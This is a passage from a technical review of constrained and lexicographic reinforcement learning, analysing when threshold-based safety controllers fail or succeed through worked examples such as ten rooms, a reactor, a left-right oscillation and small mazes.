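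For undiscounted runs, Chen and colleagues show that replacing the joint chance constraint with the stricter time share lowers the best achievable reward by at most about λδ, where λ measures how much reward is lost when the constraint is tightened slightly. The loss is small when the constraint is easy to satisfy. In practice, the expected-cost form can be easier to learn from. Mestres and colleagues found that training directly on the joint constraint tended to stall, possibly because one pass-or-fail signal per run gives the algorithm little information. They trained on a discounted cost instead, and their robots were safer than the guarantee required.

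### Markov's inequality

Markov's inequality applies to the overrun probability. If the total cost C of a run is never negative, then

P(C ≥ L) ≤ E[C] / L.

Suppose a plant can tolerate up to 9 violating steps in a run, and at most 5% of runs may reach the threshold of L = 10. Markov's inequality guarantees this if the expected number of violating steps per run is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. With L = 1, the inequality reduces to the union bound, because a run contains a violation exactly when it has at least 1 violating step.

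Markov's inequality uses only the mean, so its bound must hold for every distribution with that mean. In the worst case here, 5% of runs have exactly 10 violating steps and the rest have none, which makes the bound exact. If violations were independent, with the same average of 0.5 per run, fewer than one run in a billion would have 10 or more. The average could then rise to about 5.5 before 5% of 200-step runs reached 10 violations, so in this case Markov's inequality requires an average about 11 times lower than necessary.

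Geibel recognises that a limit set this way may be sub-optimal and proposes adjusting it. The designer computes policies for several limits on expected cost, estimates each policy's overrun probability from test runs, and keeps the best-performing policy that meets the target. This recovers some of the lost performance, but the probability is then an estimate from a finite number of runs.

Markov's inequality gives only a weak bound at the cart-pole threshold. If the expected discounted cost is 10, at most 10% of runs can have a discounted cost of 100 or more. For any limit of 10 or below, including a single violation, the bound is 100% or higher and so rules nothing out.

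### Which statement a safety claim needs

When a single violation is harmful in itself, the claim should be about run risk. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a single collision is unacceptable however low the average is. Schmid and colleagues also argue that safety in tasks of finite length generally makes more sense as a property of the whole run.

The claim must state a time horizon. Under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, as it is for the two-state machine unless the machine eventually stops running. Shen and colleagues therefore require that, whenever the system is in a safe state, it stays safe for the next T steps with the stated probability. The claim must also specify the starting states, since the choice of starting angles alone put the cart-pole's run risk at 40% or more.

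Run risk counts a one-step excursion the same as a violation that lasts the whole run, so once a run has failed, the constraint gives the controller no reason to avoid further violations. Schmid and colleagues warn that when every safe action has a high cost, the optimal policy may even favour actions that are likely to violate the constraint. If the length of a violation matters, the designer also needs a limit on time share or total cost.

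A time share is enough when harm builds up gradually and averages out, as with wear or routine emissions. The overrun probability is the better measure for a battery or a fixed pollutant allowance per batch. The unsafe-start probability is useful when an operator can inspect the starting state and refuse to begin.

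## Which value function has to be exact

In Property 2, Giuseppi and Pietrabissa assume that the networks are "exact representations of the state-action value functions". That phrase could mean two things in their paper. The formal definitions, including that of the admissible action sets, use Q^π, the value function of the policy in use. But when they describe the training, they write that each network estimates Q*, the optimal action-value function for its own cost.

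Small examples show what can be proved under each reading. Their critics are exact, so any failure comes from the action rule. Costs are undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

### Ten rooms

A robot has to cross ten rooms in a row. In each room it can move fast, which costs 1 and has a 0.02 probability of a fall that ends the run, or move slowly, which costs 2 and has no risk of a fall. At most 5% of runs may end in a fall. A fall has a constraint cost of 1, so the expected total constraint cost is the probability of falling.

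Under exact Q*, a slow move has a constraint value of 0 and a fast move has a value of 0.02, because the robot could move slowly in every later room. Both values are below 0.05, so the controller allows both moves in every room. The primary critic always ranks the fast move higher, so the robot moves fast ten times and falls with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%.

The value of 0.02 correctly gives the risk of one fast move followed by slow ones, but the controller never follows a fast move with slow ones. Under exact Q*, an action is admissible if some continuation would meet the constraint, even if the controller doesn't follow that continuation. The controller applies the full 5% allowance again in each room, so the total risk has no useful limit and would be 86.7% with 100 rooms.

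Changing the fixed threshold on Q* would not help, because any threshold of 0.02 or more allows the fast move everywhere and any lower threshold forbids it everywhere. Two fast moves have a total risk of 3.96% and three have 5.88%, so a deterministic policy can make at most two within the risk limit. A completed crossing then costs 18, compared with 10 for the reckless robot and 20 for one that always moves slowly.

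The same problem affects shields, programs that block or replace the unsafe actions of another controller. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the safest policy has a failure probability of 0.1. Two successive states each offer a risky action. Taking one raises the probability to 0.19, and taking both raises it to 0.271. With a limit of 0.2, a test based on the safest continuation allows both. The later risky action is acceptable only if the agent did not take the earlier one, and the current state does not record whether it did.

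Heck and colleagues also prove that the difficulty is not limited to this test. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state problem in which no shield can make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. In the problem for a limit of 0.5, the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each of these states has a harmless action and an action that leads to certain failure. A policy may take the failing action in one of the two states, but not in both. A shield observes only the state the system reached, so it has no information about what the policy would have done in the other.

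In that problem, the exact-Q* test blocks the failing action in both states because the action's value of 1 exceeds 0.5. The test is therefore too strict there, but too lenient in the ten rooms. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa acknowledge only the strictness, calling the lexicographic approach conservative because it imposes each constraint from every state, not just on average over the starting states. But the fast-moving robot also breaks this stricter requirement, because its risk is above 5% from each of the first eight rooms.

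The test is sound when there is a single constraint and the threshold is zero. If constraint costs are never negative and an action has Q* = 0, the current step incurs no constraint cost and every possible next state has an action with Q* = 0. The controller takes such an action at each step, so it never incurs a constraint cost. Heck and colleagues restate the corresponding result for classical shields, which are both safe and fully permissive when the limit is zero.

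*Assured RL* (2020) makes a similar separation for constraints that must hold with probability 1, splitting the value function into one part that checks whether a policy is feasible and another that measures its return. When the threshold is above zero, feasibility is no longer a yes-or-no property of each step, because the controller can use the permitted violation more than once.

### Two constraints that conflict later

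A threshold of 0 is not enough when there are two constraints. Suppose a reactor can heat up quickly, at a cost of 1, or slowly, at a cost of 2. Slow heating breaks no limit. After quick heating, the operator must either open a vent, which breaks the emissions limit, or keep it closed, which breaks the temperature limit. Each violation has a constraint cost of 1, both thresholds are 0, and the temperature limit has priority.

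| State | Action | Q* for temperature | Q* for emissions | Q* for operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Heat quickly | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Start | Heat slowly | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After quick heating | Open the vent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After quick heating | Keep it closed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Quick heating passes both tests and is cheaper than slow heating, so the controller chooses it. After that, no available action meets both limits. The fallback opens the vent to keep the temperature within its limit, and the reactor exceeds its emissions limit, although slow heating would have met both.

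Both values of 0 for quick heating are correct, but the temperature value is calculated with the vent open afterwards and the emissions value with it closed. Minimising each value separately shows that every constraint has a suitable continuation, but does not show that the same continuation suits them all.

Li and Czarnecki's training targets would remove this error because they use only the later actions that the temperature constraint allows. Opening the vent is the only such action, so the emissions critic would give quick heating a value of 1 and the controller would reject it.

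Another repair is to merge the constraints before looking for a later policy that satisfies them. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) defines a joint cost that is 0 when every constraint is within its bound and otherwise equals the sum of the excesses. An action is feasible only if a single later policy can keep this joint cost at 0 in every outcome. Quick heating fails this test with a joint cost of 1, and slow heating passes.

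The joint cost has two disadvantages for a lexicographic controller. Its definition contains the bounds, so changing a bound means retraining the model. It also adds the excesses together, which discards the ranking. If no action is feasible, it treats one unit of excess temperature and one unit of excess emissions as equally bad.

### A cheap exit that the constraint forbids

The primary critic can cause a loss even when the controller meets every constraint. Suppose a delivery robot can leave a building by two corridors. Corridor A costs 1 and leads to two exits. One exit is free but goes through a forbidden area, and the other is permitted but costs 10. Corridor B costs 2 and leads straight outside.

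An exact primary critic trained on operating cost alone gives corridor A a value of 1, calculated as if the robot will use the zero-cost exit, and corridor B a value of 2. Both corridors pass the constraint test because each has a permitted exit, so the controller chooses corridor A for its lower value. There, the constraint rules out the zero-cost exit, and the robot has to use the other one, which has a cost of 10. The total cost is 11, although 2 was possible. If the permitted exit had a cost of 1,000, the total would be 1,001.

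*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to prove that masking unsafe actions after training can give a sub-optimal policy. Ordinary Q-learning takes an unsafe path with a return of 3. By the time the mask blocks the unsafe action, the agent has already passed the turning for a safe path with a return of 2, so it takes a safe path with a return of 1. The agent that drove into the hollow of the U-shaped obstacle in Rietz and colleagues' simulation made the same kind of error.

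Kalweit and colleagues fix this by restricting the training target to the safe actions in the next state. For the delivery robot, corridor A would then have a value of 11, and the controller would choose corridor B. They also tested the change on larger versions of their example, with up to ten tempting but unsafe branches, and compared it with Q-learning that had an infinite penalty for entering an unsafe state. Their method needed 25% fewer samples with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten, because it does not use samples to rule out forbidden paths.

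A version of the method based on policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, provably converges to the best deterministic policy. The proof allows only actions with zero expected violations over the chosen horizon, so it does not cover constraints that tolerate some risk.

### Critics for the policy in use

All three examples fail because a critic assumes later behaviour that differs from the controller's. An obvious response is to require critics that equal Q^π for the policy in use. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Russell and Zimdars, supports this in a related design, where an arbitrator adds up the action values of several learners and takes the action with the highest sum. The combined agent reaches a globally optimal policy if each learner uses SARSA, which evaluates the policy in use, but a sub-optimal one if each uses Q-learning.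 The arbitrator has no thresholds, so the result does not carry over directly to a lexicographic controller.

In the three examples, exact Q^π does solve the problem:

| Example | Result with exact Q* | Result with exact Q^π |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rooms, 5% limit | 18.3% of runs fail | 3.96% of runs fail |
| Two constraints | emissions limit broken | both limits met |
| Forbidden exit | cost of 11 | cost of 2 |

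In these examples, no state can occur twice in a run, so the critics and the policy can be worked out together, backward from the end of the run. In the last room, a fast move has a risk of 0.02 and is allowed. In the ninth, the risk is 0.0396 because another fast move will follow, and the move is still allowed. In the eighth, the risk would be 0.0588, which is too high, so the robot moves slowly there and in every earlier room.

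The resulting policy is a fixed point, meaning that applying the action rule to the policy's own exact critics returns the same policy. If the admissible set is never empty, a fixed point is feasible from every state, because the critic's value for the chosen action is the policy's true constraint cost and the rule allows only actions whose value is at most K.

A fixed point may not have the lowest primary cost. Suppose a slow move in the first room costs 6 instead of 2. The calculation from the end still uses up the allowance in the last two rooms, so a completed crossing costs 22. Moving fast in the first room and one other room would carry the same risk and cost 18. Exact Q^π is therefore enough to prove that a fixed point is feasible, but optimality requires further conditions.

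### An action that is safe only once

When a run can return to an earlier state, a fixed point may not exist. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) prove this in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a problem with only one real decision.

An agent starts in state 1, with a failure state to its left and state 2 to its right. It chooses left or right, moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.7, and otherwise moves in the opposite direction. In state 2 it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to state 1 with probability 0.7. Each step costs 1, with a discount factor of 0.95. The undiscounted probability of failure must be at most 0.85.

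Only two deterministic policies exist. Let F be the probability of failure from state 1. An agent that always goes left fails at once with probability 0.7, and otherwise returns from state 2 with probability 0.7, so

F = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × F, which gives F = 0.886.

An agent that always goes right fails with probability F, where F = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × F, which gives F = 0.588. If it goes left once and then returns to its usual policy, it fails with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.588 = 0.824.

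| Policy in use | Failure if left now | Failure if right now | Cost if left now | Cost if right now | Action chosen by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.85 | 2.99 | left |
| Always left | 0.886 | 0.734 | 1.59 | 2.37 | right |

Left always has the lower cost because it tends to end the run sooner, by failing. When the policy is to go right, left has a risk of 0.824, which is within the limit, so the rule switches to left. When the policy is to go left, its risk is 0.886, which exceeds the limit, so the rule switches back. With exact evaluation at every stage, the policy alternates between left and right forever.

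Any limit from 0.824 up to, but not including, 0.886 causes the oscillation. It can also occur when failure is discounted. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Giuseppi and Pietrabissa used, the two values become 0.821 and 0.884, so a limit of 0.85 still causes it.

Using the exact Q* would avoid the oscillation but give a worse result. Q* for left is calculated as if the controller then behaves as safely as possible, which means going right, so its value is 0.824 and left passes. But the controller would actually go left on every visit and fail with probability 0.886.

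Policy iteration does not have this problem when it minimises a single cost. If changing an action once and then returning to the old policy lowers the cost, making the change permanent lowers it at least as much. The same rule does not hold for staying below a threshold. Going left once raises the risk from 0.588 to 0.824, and going left again on each return to state 1 raises it further.

Always going right is the only deterministic policy that meets the limit from state 1, so it is the best feasible one. But it is not a fixed point of the action rule, which switches away from it because left is both admissible and lower in cost according to the policy's exact critics.

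In a follow-up paper, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023) use the same numbers to show that the best policy can depend on the starting state. From state 2, always going left has a failure probability of 0.620, which meets the limit, and a cost of 2.05 instead of 2.99. Left is therefore the better policy from state 2 but right is better from state 1, and no deterministic policy is best from both.

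The instability is easy to overlook because some training settings can make the oscillation look like ordinary random variation, as Lee and colleagues observed. They expect this to be especially likely with function approximation, where engineers are less surprised when training does not settle. They add that the examples of Kalweit and colleagues do not reveal the problem. However, Kalweit and colleagues estimate the constraint cost under the current policy for constraints over several steps, so a tolerance above zero could cause the same oscillation.

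### Recursive constraints

Lee and colleagues address this by keeping an action admissible only if it has passed the test at every iteration so far. In their example, going left passes at the first iteration with 0.824, and the agent adopts it. At the second iteration, going left fails with 0.886 and is permanently excluded. The agent returns to going right and does not switch again.

This works when the algorithm evaluates each policy exactly before changing it. Most learning algorithms change the policy while their estimates are still poor, and the initial estimates are often random. A bad early estimate could then exclude a good action for the rest of training.

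To avoid this, the full method uses successively longer horizons instead of successive iterations. It starts with the probability of failing at the next step, which depends only on the current action, not on any policy. It removes the actions whose probability exceeds the limit and finds the best policy among those that remain. It then estimates the probability of failing within two steps under that policy, removes more actions, and continues up to a horizon of N steps. The sets of admissible actions are finite and can only shrink, so they eventually stop changing.

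In the ten rooms, every fast move passes at horizons of one and two steps. At three steps, a fast move in any of the first eight rooms has a risk of 5.88%, because the current policy would follow it with two more fast moves. The method removes those eight actions and keeps the fast moves in the last two rooms. The resulting policy is the same as the fixed point, with a failure probability of 3.96%.

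Lee and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with a cliff, where each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.5 and in a random direction otherwise. They compared it with value iteration using the plain threshold rule. Over a wide range of limits around 0.8, the plain rule's risk estimates were within the limit when the true risk was above it, and its values had not converged after 50 iterations. With recursive constraints and a horizon of 15 steps, the values converged and the policies stayed within the limit.

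The remedy needs a model of the transition probabilities, and it controls failure only within the chosen horizon. To save computation, it reuses a risk estimate from the previous horizon instead of evaluating the current policy. This usually overstates the risk, so the remedy may permanently exclude acceptable actions. The evidence that it works beyond the two-state example comes from one small grid.

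*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* proposes an alternative rule. In states where the current policy meets the limit, the rule allows only actions whose risk is no higher than the current policy's, even if that is far below the limit. In states where the policy exceeds the limit, the rule takes the least risky action. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki prove that the risk never rises from one iteration to the next and that the policy converges after finitely many iterations.

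The drawback is that the result depends on the starting policy. If the robot in the ten rooms starts by moving slowly everywhere, its risk is 0, so the rule never allows a fast move, and a completed crossing has a cost of 20. If it starts by moving fast everywhere, the rule makes it slow down in the first eight rooms, and the cost is 18. A cautious starting policy, the natural choice for a real plant, can therefore keep the cost higher than necessary.

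The same paper relaxes this rule with adaptive hysteresis. An action that is currently admissible has to meet only the original limit. Once excluded, it can return only if its risk is no higher than that of the current policy. In the left–right example, left fails with a risk of 0.886. To return, it would need a risk of 0.588 or less, but its risk is then 0.824, so the policy stays with right. The resulting policies were less conservative than those of the stable rule and of recursive constraints. However, the method is a heuristic, and the convergence proof does not cover it.

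*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows how to compute near-optimal deterministic policies efficiently for a broad class of costs, without a fixed threshold in each state. Methods that track the remaining risk budget also avoid granting the same allowance twice.

### Property 2 under each reading

If "exact" means equal to Q* for each cost alone, Property 2 holds only in a narrow sense. By construction, the controller chooses the action whose list of critic values ranks best in each state. In Remark 1, Giuseppi and Pietrabissa make the stronger claim that the policy solves the constrained problem whenever a feasible policy exists. The ten rooms are a counterexample to the policy's feasibility, and the forbidden exit is a counterexample to its optimality. With exact Q*, an empty admissible set does prove that the constraints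 are unattainable, and a single constraint with a threshold of zero is guaranteed not to be violated.

The most favourable reading of Property 2 starts from Property 1, which Giuseppi and Pietrabissa take from earlier work by Gábor and colleagues and by Panfili, Pietrabissa and colleagues. In the latter, the controller chose each action by the lexicographic rule and then updated its value estimates. Property 1 states that learning or dynamic programming with the lexicographic approach finds a policy that is optimal in the ranked order, and it defines that order with Q^π. Property 2 would then mean that a network that stores these Q^π values exactly leads to the same policy as a table. This reading makes Property 2 correct and modest, and it fits Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's description of it as a straightforward consequence of Property 1.

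Any gap in Property 1 then also affects Property 2. Property 1 relies on standard convergence results, which do not extend to the thresholded rule in general, as the left–right example shows. There, neither policy is consistent with its own exact critics, so no network could satisfy the assumption of Property 2. If a fixed point exists and its admissible sets are never empty, exact Q^π guarantees feasibility from every state, but it guarantees the lowest primary cost only under further conditions.

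The favourable reading also conflicts with the method's main practical benefit, which is that engineers can change thresholds without retraining. Q^π depends on the thresholds, because a new threshold changes the policy. Suppose the ten-room robot has exact Q^π critics for the 5% limit, and an engineer raises the limit to 10%. The old critics give a fast move in each of the first eight rooms a risk of 5.88%, so every fast move now meets the limit. The robot then moves fast in every room and falls in 18.3% of runs, well above the new limit.

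The same conflict arises in the cart-pole experiment, where Lex(5) and Lex(15) shared a position critic. The cart was out of position in at least 8.5% of steps under Lex(15), compared with 0.3% under Lex(5), so the critic could not have equalled Q^π for both controllers. It could have equalled Q* for both, but exact Q* does not guarantee that either controller meets its constraints.

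## When a lexicographic policy is optimal

In the ten rooms, actions that each met a threshold on Q* together exceeded it. A policy that instead takes an action with the lowest Q* in every state has the lowest possible cost, however it breaks ties. The known optimality results for lexicographic policies depend on this difference between meeting a threshold and minimizing Q*.

### Strict rankings

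When costs are ranked without thresholds, let A₁(s) be the set of actions in state s with the lowest Q* for the first cost. A policy has the lowest first cost from every state if and only if it always chooses actions from A₁. Minimising the second cost is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process restricted to the actions in A₁. The best actions in that process form a subset A₂ of A₁, over which the third cost is minimised.

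Each lower-priority critic must therefore learn over the actions that the higher priorities leave. For the second cost, the training target is

y₂ = c₂(s, a, s′) + γ min Q₂(s′, a′), with a′ restricted to A₁(s′).

If the minimum covered all actions, the critic's values would be based on later actions that the first cost rules out, just as the delivery robot's critic based its values on using the forbidden exit.

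Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, treat a more general case, in which a policy's value is a vector and a fixed total order ranks the vectors. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns the backup, the operation on the right-hand side of a Bellman equation. For finitely many states and actions, it has four main conditions:

- Better values for the next states never give a worse value for the present one.
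- The backup for a fixed policy is continuous and shrinks the difference between any two value estimates by a constant factor.
- Every bounded set of vectors has a least upper bound in the order, and the limit of an improving sequence is at least as good as its first member.
- Repeating the optimal backup leads to the same fixed point from any bounded starting estimate.

The fixed point is then the optimal value function, and a policy that takes the best action according to it is optimal.

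The last condition is the hard one for a lexicographic order, because a tiny change in the first cost can change which action is best, and so change the second cost by any amount. The usual proof that errors shrink with each pass therefore fails. Gábor and colleagues instead use a componentwise condition, which requires that, for a given action, the backed-up value of each cost may depend only on the values of that cost in the next states. Discounted totals meet this condition because each cost adds up separately. The first cost then converges as in ordinary value iteration. Once its set of best actions stops changing, the second cost converges too, and the same argument applies to each later cost in the ranking.

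The 1998 paper's version of Q-learning updates the second component using only the actions that are best for the first, and the paper describes using all the actions as an error. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa cite this work for Property 1, but their training targets take the minimum over all the actions. The 1998 theorem therefore does not cover critics trained this way.

Gábor and colleagues tested a lexicographic ordering on noughts and crosses, ranking winning or drawing above finishing quickly. Against five opponents, from perfect to random, the two-criterion learner avoided defeat in 85% to 100% of the endings it could reach. A learner with only the first criterion did so in 73% to 76%. The ranking itself may explain little of this difference, because the second criterion made untried moves look attractive, and the single-criterion learner did about as well once it explored deliberately.

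The same layering works for some costs that are not additive. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) ranks the highest single cost of a run first and total costs after it. The state includes the highest cost so far, so this first objective has its own Bellman equation. Each later layer chooses among the actions that are optimal, within a small tolerance, for the earlier layers.

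### The correction prompted by Geibel

In the 1998 paper, Gábor and colleagues also tried to turn a constrained problem into a ranked one. Their example is Leibniz's ass, which stands halfway between two plates of food. If it eats from one plate, a thief may empty the other. It has to eat a critical amount to survive and should otherwise lose as little food as possible. They used a thresholded lexicographic order, which counts the food eaten only up to the critical amount. All policies that keep the animal alive therefore tie on food eaten and are ranked by how much food they lose to theft.

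However, to obtain a Bellman equation, they had to apply the cap at every step, not just to the final total. In a note added in 2004, they thank Peter Geibel for pointing out a problem with the original transformation. The revised text presents the capped recursion as an approximation that may lose the optimal solution.

Suppose the critical amount is 1, and an action leads to 2 units of food or to none with equal probability. The expected amount is 1, which is enough. But the recursion caps the 2 units at 1 before averaging, so it gets 0.5 and rejects the action, even if the action would have prevented the most thefts. The error is at least conservative, because a policy that reaches the critical amount under the recursion also reaches it in reality. The equivalent recursion for costs would let the robot in the ten rooms move fast only in the last room, at a cost of 19 when 18 was possible.

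Theorem 2.1 still holds after the correction, but it applies to the capped recursion, which solves a different problem from the constrained one. Li and Czarnecki dropped the cap in their driving controller, partly because the cap biases estimates made from sampled transitions.

### Ties and the tolerance condition

The argument that costs converge one after another can fail when two actions tie. With γ = 0.8, a cost of 1 now and a cost of 0.2 at every step forever have the same discounted total, 1. But value iteration that starts from zero estimates the second total at 0.89 after ten passes, and the estimate never reaches 1. The second option therefore always appears to have a strictly lower cost, so the next cost in the ranking is never used to choose between them.

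Skalse and colleagues therefore treat two actions as tied when their values differ by no more than a tolerance τ. Their Theorem 1 proves that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

| Condition | Role |
|---|---|
| The states and actions are finite | A table can hold every value |
| The rewards are bounded | No single step can dominate the total |
| The discount factors are below 1, or every run ends with probability 1 | The totals are finite |
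| The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares do not | The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and noise averages out |
| The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions in any state, for any reward | The algorithm can tell ties from real differences |

The fifth condition makes sense if it counts only the differences between unequal values, and the proof also works on that reading. Taken literally, the condition excludes exact ties, because a tie makes the smallest difference 0 and no positive tolerance is below 0. Without ties, the first reward alone would determine every action, so there would be no reason to rank the rewards.

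The condition is still hard to check because it depends on the true values, which the algorithm is supposed to find. In the two-state machine, the constraint cost under Q* is 0 for resting and 0.2 for running when the machine is cool, and 1.0 and 1.8 when it is hot, so the tolerance must be below 0.2. A tolerance of 0.1 gives the correct policy for a strict ranking, which is to rest at every step. With a tolerance of 0.25, running a cool machine ties with resting it, and the choice depends on lost output. The machine then runs whenever it is cool, which raises its constraint cost from 0 to 0.83. Without the true values, an engineer would have no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.25.

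By Proposition 1, under the first four conditions and for any positive tolerance τ, the eventual loss is at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the first and second rewards. For the machine with a tolerance of 0.25, the bound is 1.25 and the actual loss is 0.83.

No such bound exists for the third reward. Suppose one action is slightly worse than the best on the first reward, within the tolerance, but much better on the second. It passes the first comparison and wins the second, so the agent takes it however bad its third reward is. The proposition also does not rule out that the policy keeps oscillating.

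Theorem 1 assumes a table of values, but Skalse and colleagues also tested a version with deep Q-networks on three tasks, with safety ranked above performance. On a cart-pole task with an unsafe region, it earned the most reward of the safer methods. On a large grid with unsafe squares, it was the safest method but earned no reward. At a busy road junction, every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random.

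### A threshold of zero

A single constraint with a threshold of zero behaves like the first cost in a strict ranking. Suppose the constraint costs are never negative, the critic equals Q*, and action a has Q*(s, a) = 0. The Bellman equation then gives

0 = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( c(s, a, s′) + γ min Q*(s′, a′) ).

No term in this sum can be negative, so every term must be 0. The current step therefore causes no violation, and every possible next state has an action with Q* = 0. The controller always takes such an action, so no violation ever occurs.

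Conversely, the test allows every policy that never violates the constraint. Such a policy has an expected constraint cost of 0, and Q* is never higher than the expected cost under a particular policy, so every action the policy takes has Q* = 0. If the primary critic learns over the actions that pass the test, the controller achieves the lowest primary cost of any violation-free policy. With several zero thresholds, as in the reactor example, each constraint critic must likewise learn over the actions left by the constraints above it.

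In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove a related result, that a policy's expected discounted cost is zero exactly when the policy never violates the constraint. With a cost budget of zero, a designer therefore does not need to convert a probability into a threshold. They argue that a positive budget is unsuitable for hard constraints such as avoiding collisions.

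Their method also covers states from which a violation is unavoidable, where it minimises the discounted sum of violations. In a deterministic system with γ close enough to 1, this returns the system to a region where it can stay safe, provided some policy can reach such a region. With one constraint and exact Q*, the lexicographic fallback does the same because it takes the action with the lowest Q*.

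A threshold of zero is impractical when no action is free of risk. If a resting machine had a one-in-a-million chance of heating up, every action would have a positive Q*. The controller would then always use the fallback, and the machine would rest forever, however much output was lost. Ganai and colleagues also consider a zero-probability requirement too conservative for random environments, where even the safest policy may have some chance of a violation from many states.

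### How slack adds up

A designer who can accept some risk may allow slack, which lets the controller take actions that are slightly worse than the best. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) presents such a method for cars that can drive themselves on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner prioritizes roads where the car can drive itself and allows no slack. If the driver is alert, it prioritizes travel time, perhaps with a little slack so that the route can include more self-driving.

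Small shortfalls add up over a run. Let V(s) be the lowest Q* in state s, and suppose that every action the controller takes has a Q* of at most V(s) + η. If c_t is the cost of step t, writing out Q* for the action taken at that step gives

E[c_t] + γ E[V(s_{t+1})] ≤ E[V(s_t)] + η.

Multiply this inequality by γ^t and add it up over all the steps. The terms in V cancel in pairs, except for the first, which leaves

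expected total cost ≤ V(s₀) + η (1 + γ + γ² + …) = V(s₀) + η/(1 − γ).

To keep the total loss within δ, Wray and colleagues set the slack at each step to η = (1 − γ)δ. The bound on Li and Czarnecki's driving controller has the same form. This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. In a single-state example from Skalse and colleagues, one action earns η more than the other at every step, so always taking the worse action loses exactly η/(1 − γ).

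The bound also implies that the constraint cost from s₀ is at most a threshold K if the slack is at most (1 − γ)(K − V(s₀)). For example, if the machine starts cool, so that V(s₀) = 0, and K = 2, any slack up to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 meets the threshold.

| Rule | Cool machine | Hot machine | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* at most 2 | run | run | 2.5 |
| Q* within 0.4 of the best | run | rest | 0.83 |

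A fixed threshold of 2 allows the hot machine to run, because Q* for running it is only 1.8. The policy then runs the machine at every step and exceeds the limit. The slack rule rejects running because it is 0.8 worse than resting. The resulting policy is also optimal among deterministic policies within the limit, but in general the bound guarantees only feasibility.

The same derivation gives only a weak guarantee for a fixed threshold K. Since Q* is never negative, an action with Q* ≤ K is at most K worse than the best action. The fallback takes the best action for the constraint, so it adds no shortfall. For the top-ranked constraint, a fixed threshold therefore acts as a slack of up to K, and the total cost can exceed the lowest achievable by up to K/(1 − γ).

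In the cart-pole experiment, K = 10 and γ = 0.995, so this excess could be as large as 2,000. Each step in violation adds 1 to the total before discounting, so even a run that violated the constraint at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 200. The bound therefore doesn't restrict the controller, and would do so only if K were below 1. Limiting the excess to 10 would require K = 0.05, which is the value Giuseppi and Pietrabissa state for the fraction δ before dividing it by 1 − γ.

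### Where thresholded Q-learning fails

Slacks small enough to give a useful bound may leave almost no room to improve the lower objectives. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu consider such slacks generally too tight to express what a user wants. They also show that both fixed thresholds and slacks can fail on a very small maze.

The maze has three rows of three squares. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is in the middle of the top row. The direct route takes two moves but crosses a bad square. A detour along the edge takes four moves and avoids it. The agent's first objective is to reach the goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 elsewhere. Its second is to avoid bad squares, so it should take the detour.

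With γ = 0.995, the first move has a value of 0.995 on the direct route and 0.985 on the detour. The threshold must be 0.985 or less to allow the detour, but it then also allows the agent to waste moves beside the goal. Bumping into the outer wall there has a value of 0.995, because the agent could still enter the goal at the next step. Bumping into the wall avoids bad squares just as well as entering the goal does, so the threshold doesn't force the agent to finish.

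A slack has a similar problem. The detour is 0.0099 worse than the direct route, but a wasted move beside the goal is only 0.005 worse than entering it. Any slack that allows the detour therefore also allows the wasted move, which the agent can repeat forever. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that a suitable slack exists only if γ is below about 0.62, much lower than the usual values. The slack bound does not rule out this failure, because a slack of 0.0099 per step allows a total loss of nearly 2, about twice the reward for reaching the goal.

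They found another problem in a longer maze with four rows of bad squares. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5 and the middle two a penalty of 4, and avoiding any row takes two extra moves. A reasonable compromise is to avoid only the first and last rows. But values rise towards the goal, so a fixed threshold low enough to permit the first detour also permits all the later ones, and a slack large enough to permit the last detour also permits all the earlier ones. In both cases the agent avoids all four rows. The right threshold differs from state to state, and finding it would require knowing the values the agent is trying to learn.

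Switching to SARSA, which evaluates the policy in use, did not solve the problem. The policy oscillated constantly in Tercan and Prabhu's experiments, much as it does in the left–right example.

Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with an earlier failure case, in which the agent accumulates the constrained objective's costs or rewards along the way. An action value covers only future costs or rewards, so comparing it with the threshold leaves out those already accumulated. Suppose the driver with 60 euros for tolls has paid 40 and can now choose between a dull road for 15 and a pretty one for 55. Both cost less than 60, so the rule picks the pretty road, and the tolls total 95 euros.

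Thresholded Q-learning can succeed when the constraint depends only on where the run ends and the other objective rewards finishing quickly. Vamplew and colleagues had good results with it on a treasure-hunting task of this kind.

### Learning the policy directly

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters to improve the expected total from the starting state. A threshold therefore applies to the whole run rather than to each state, and costs already incurred count towards it.

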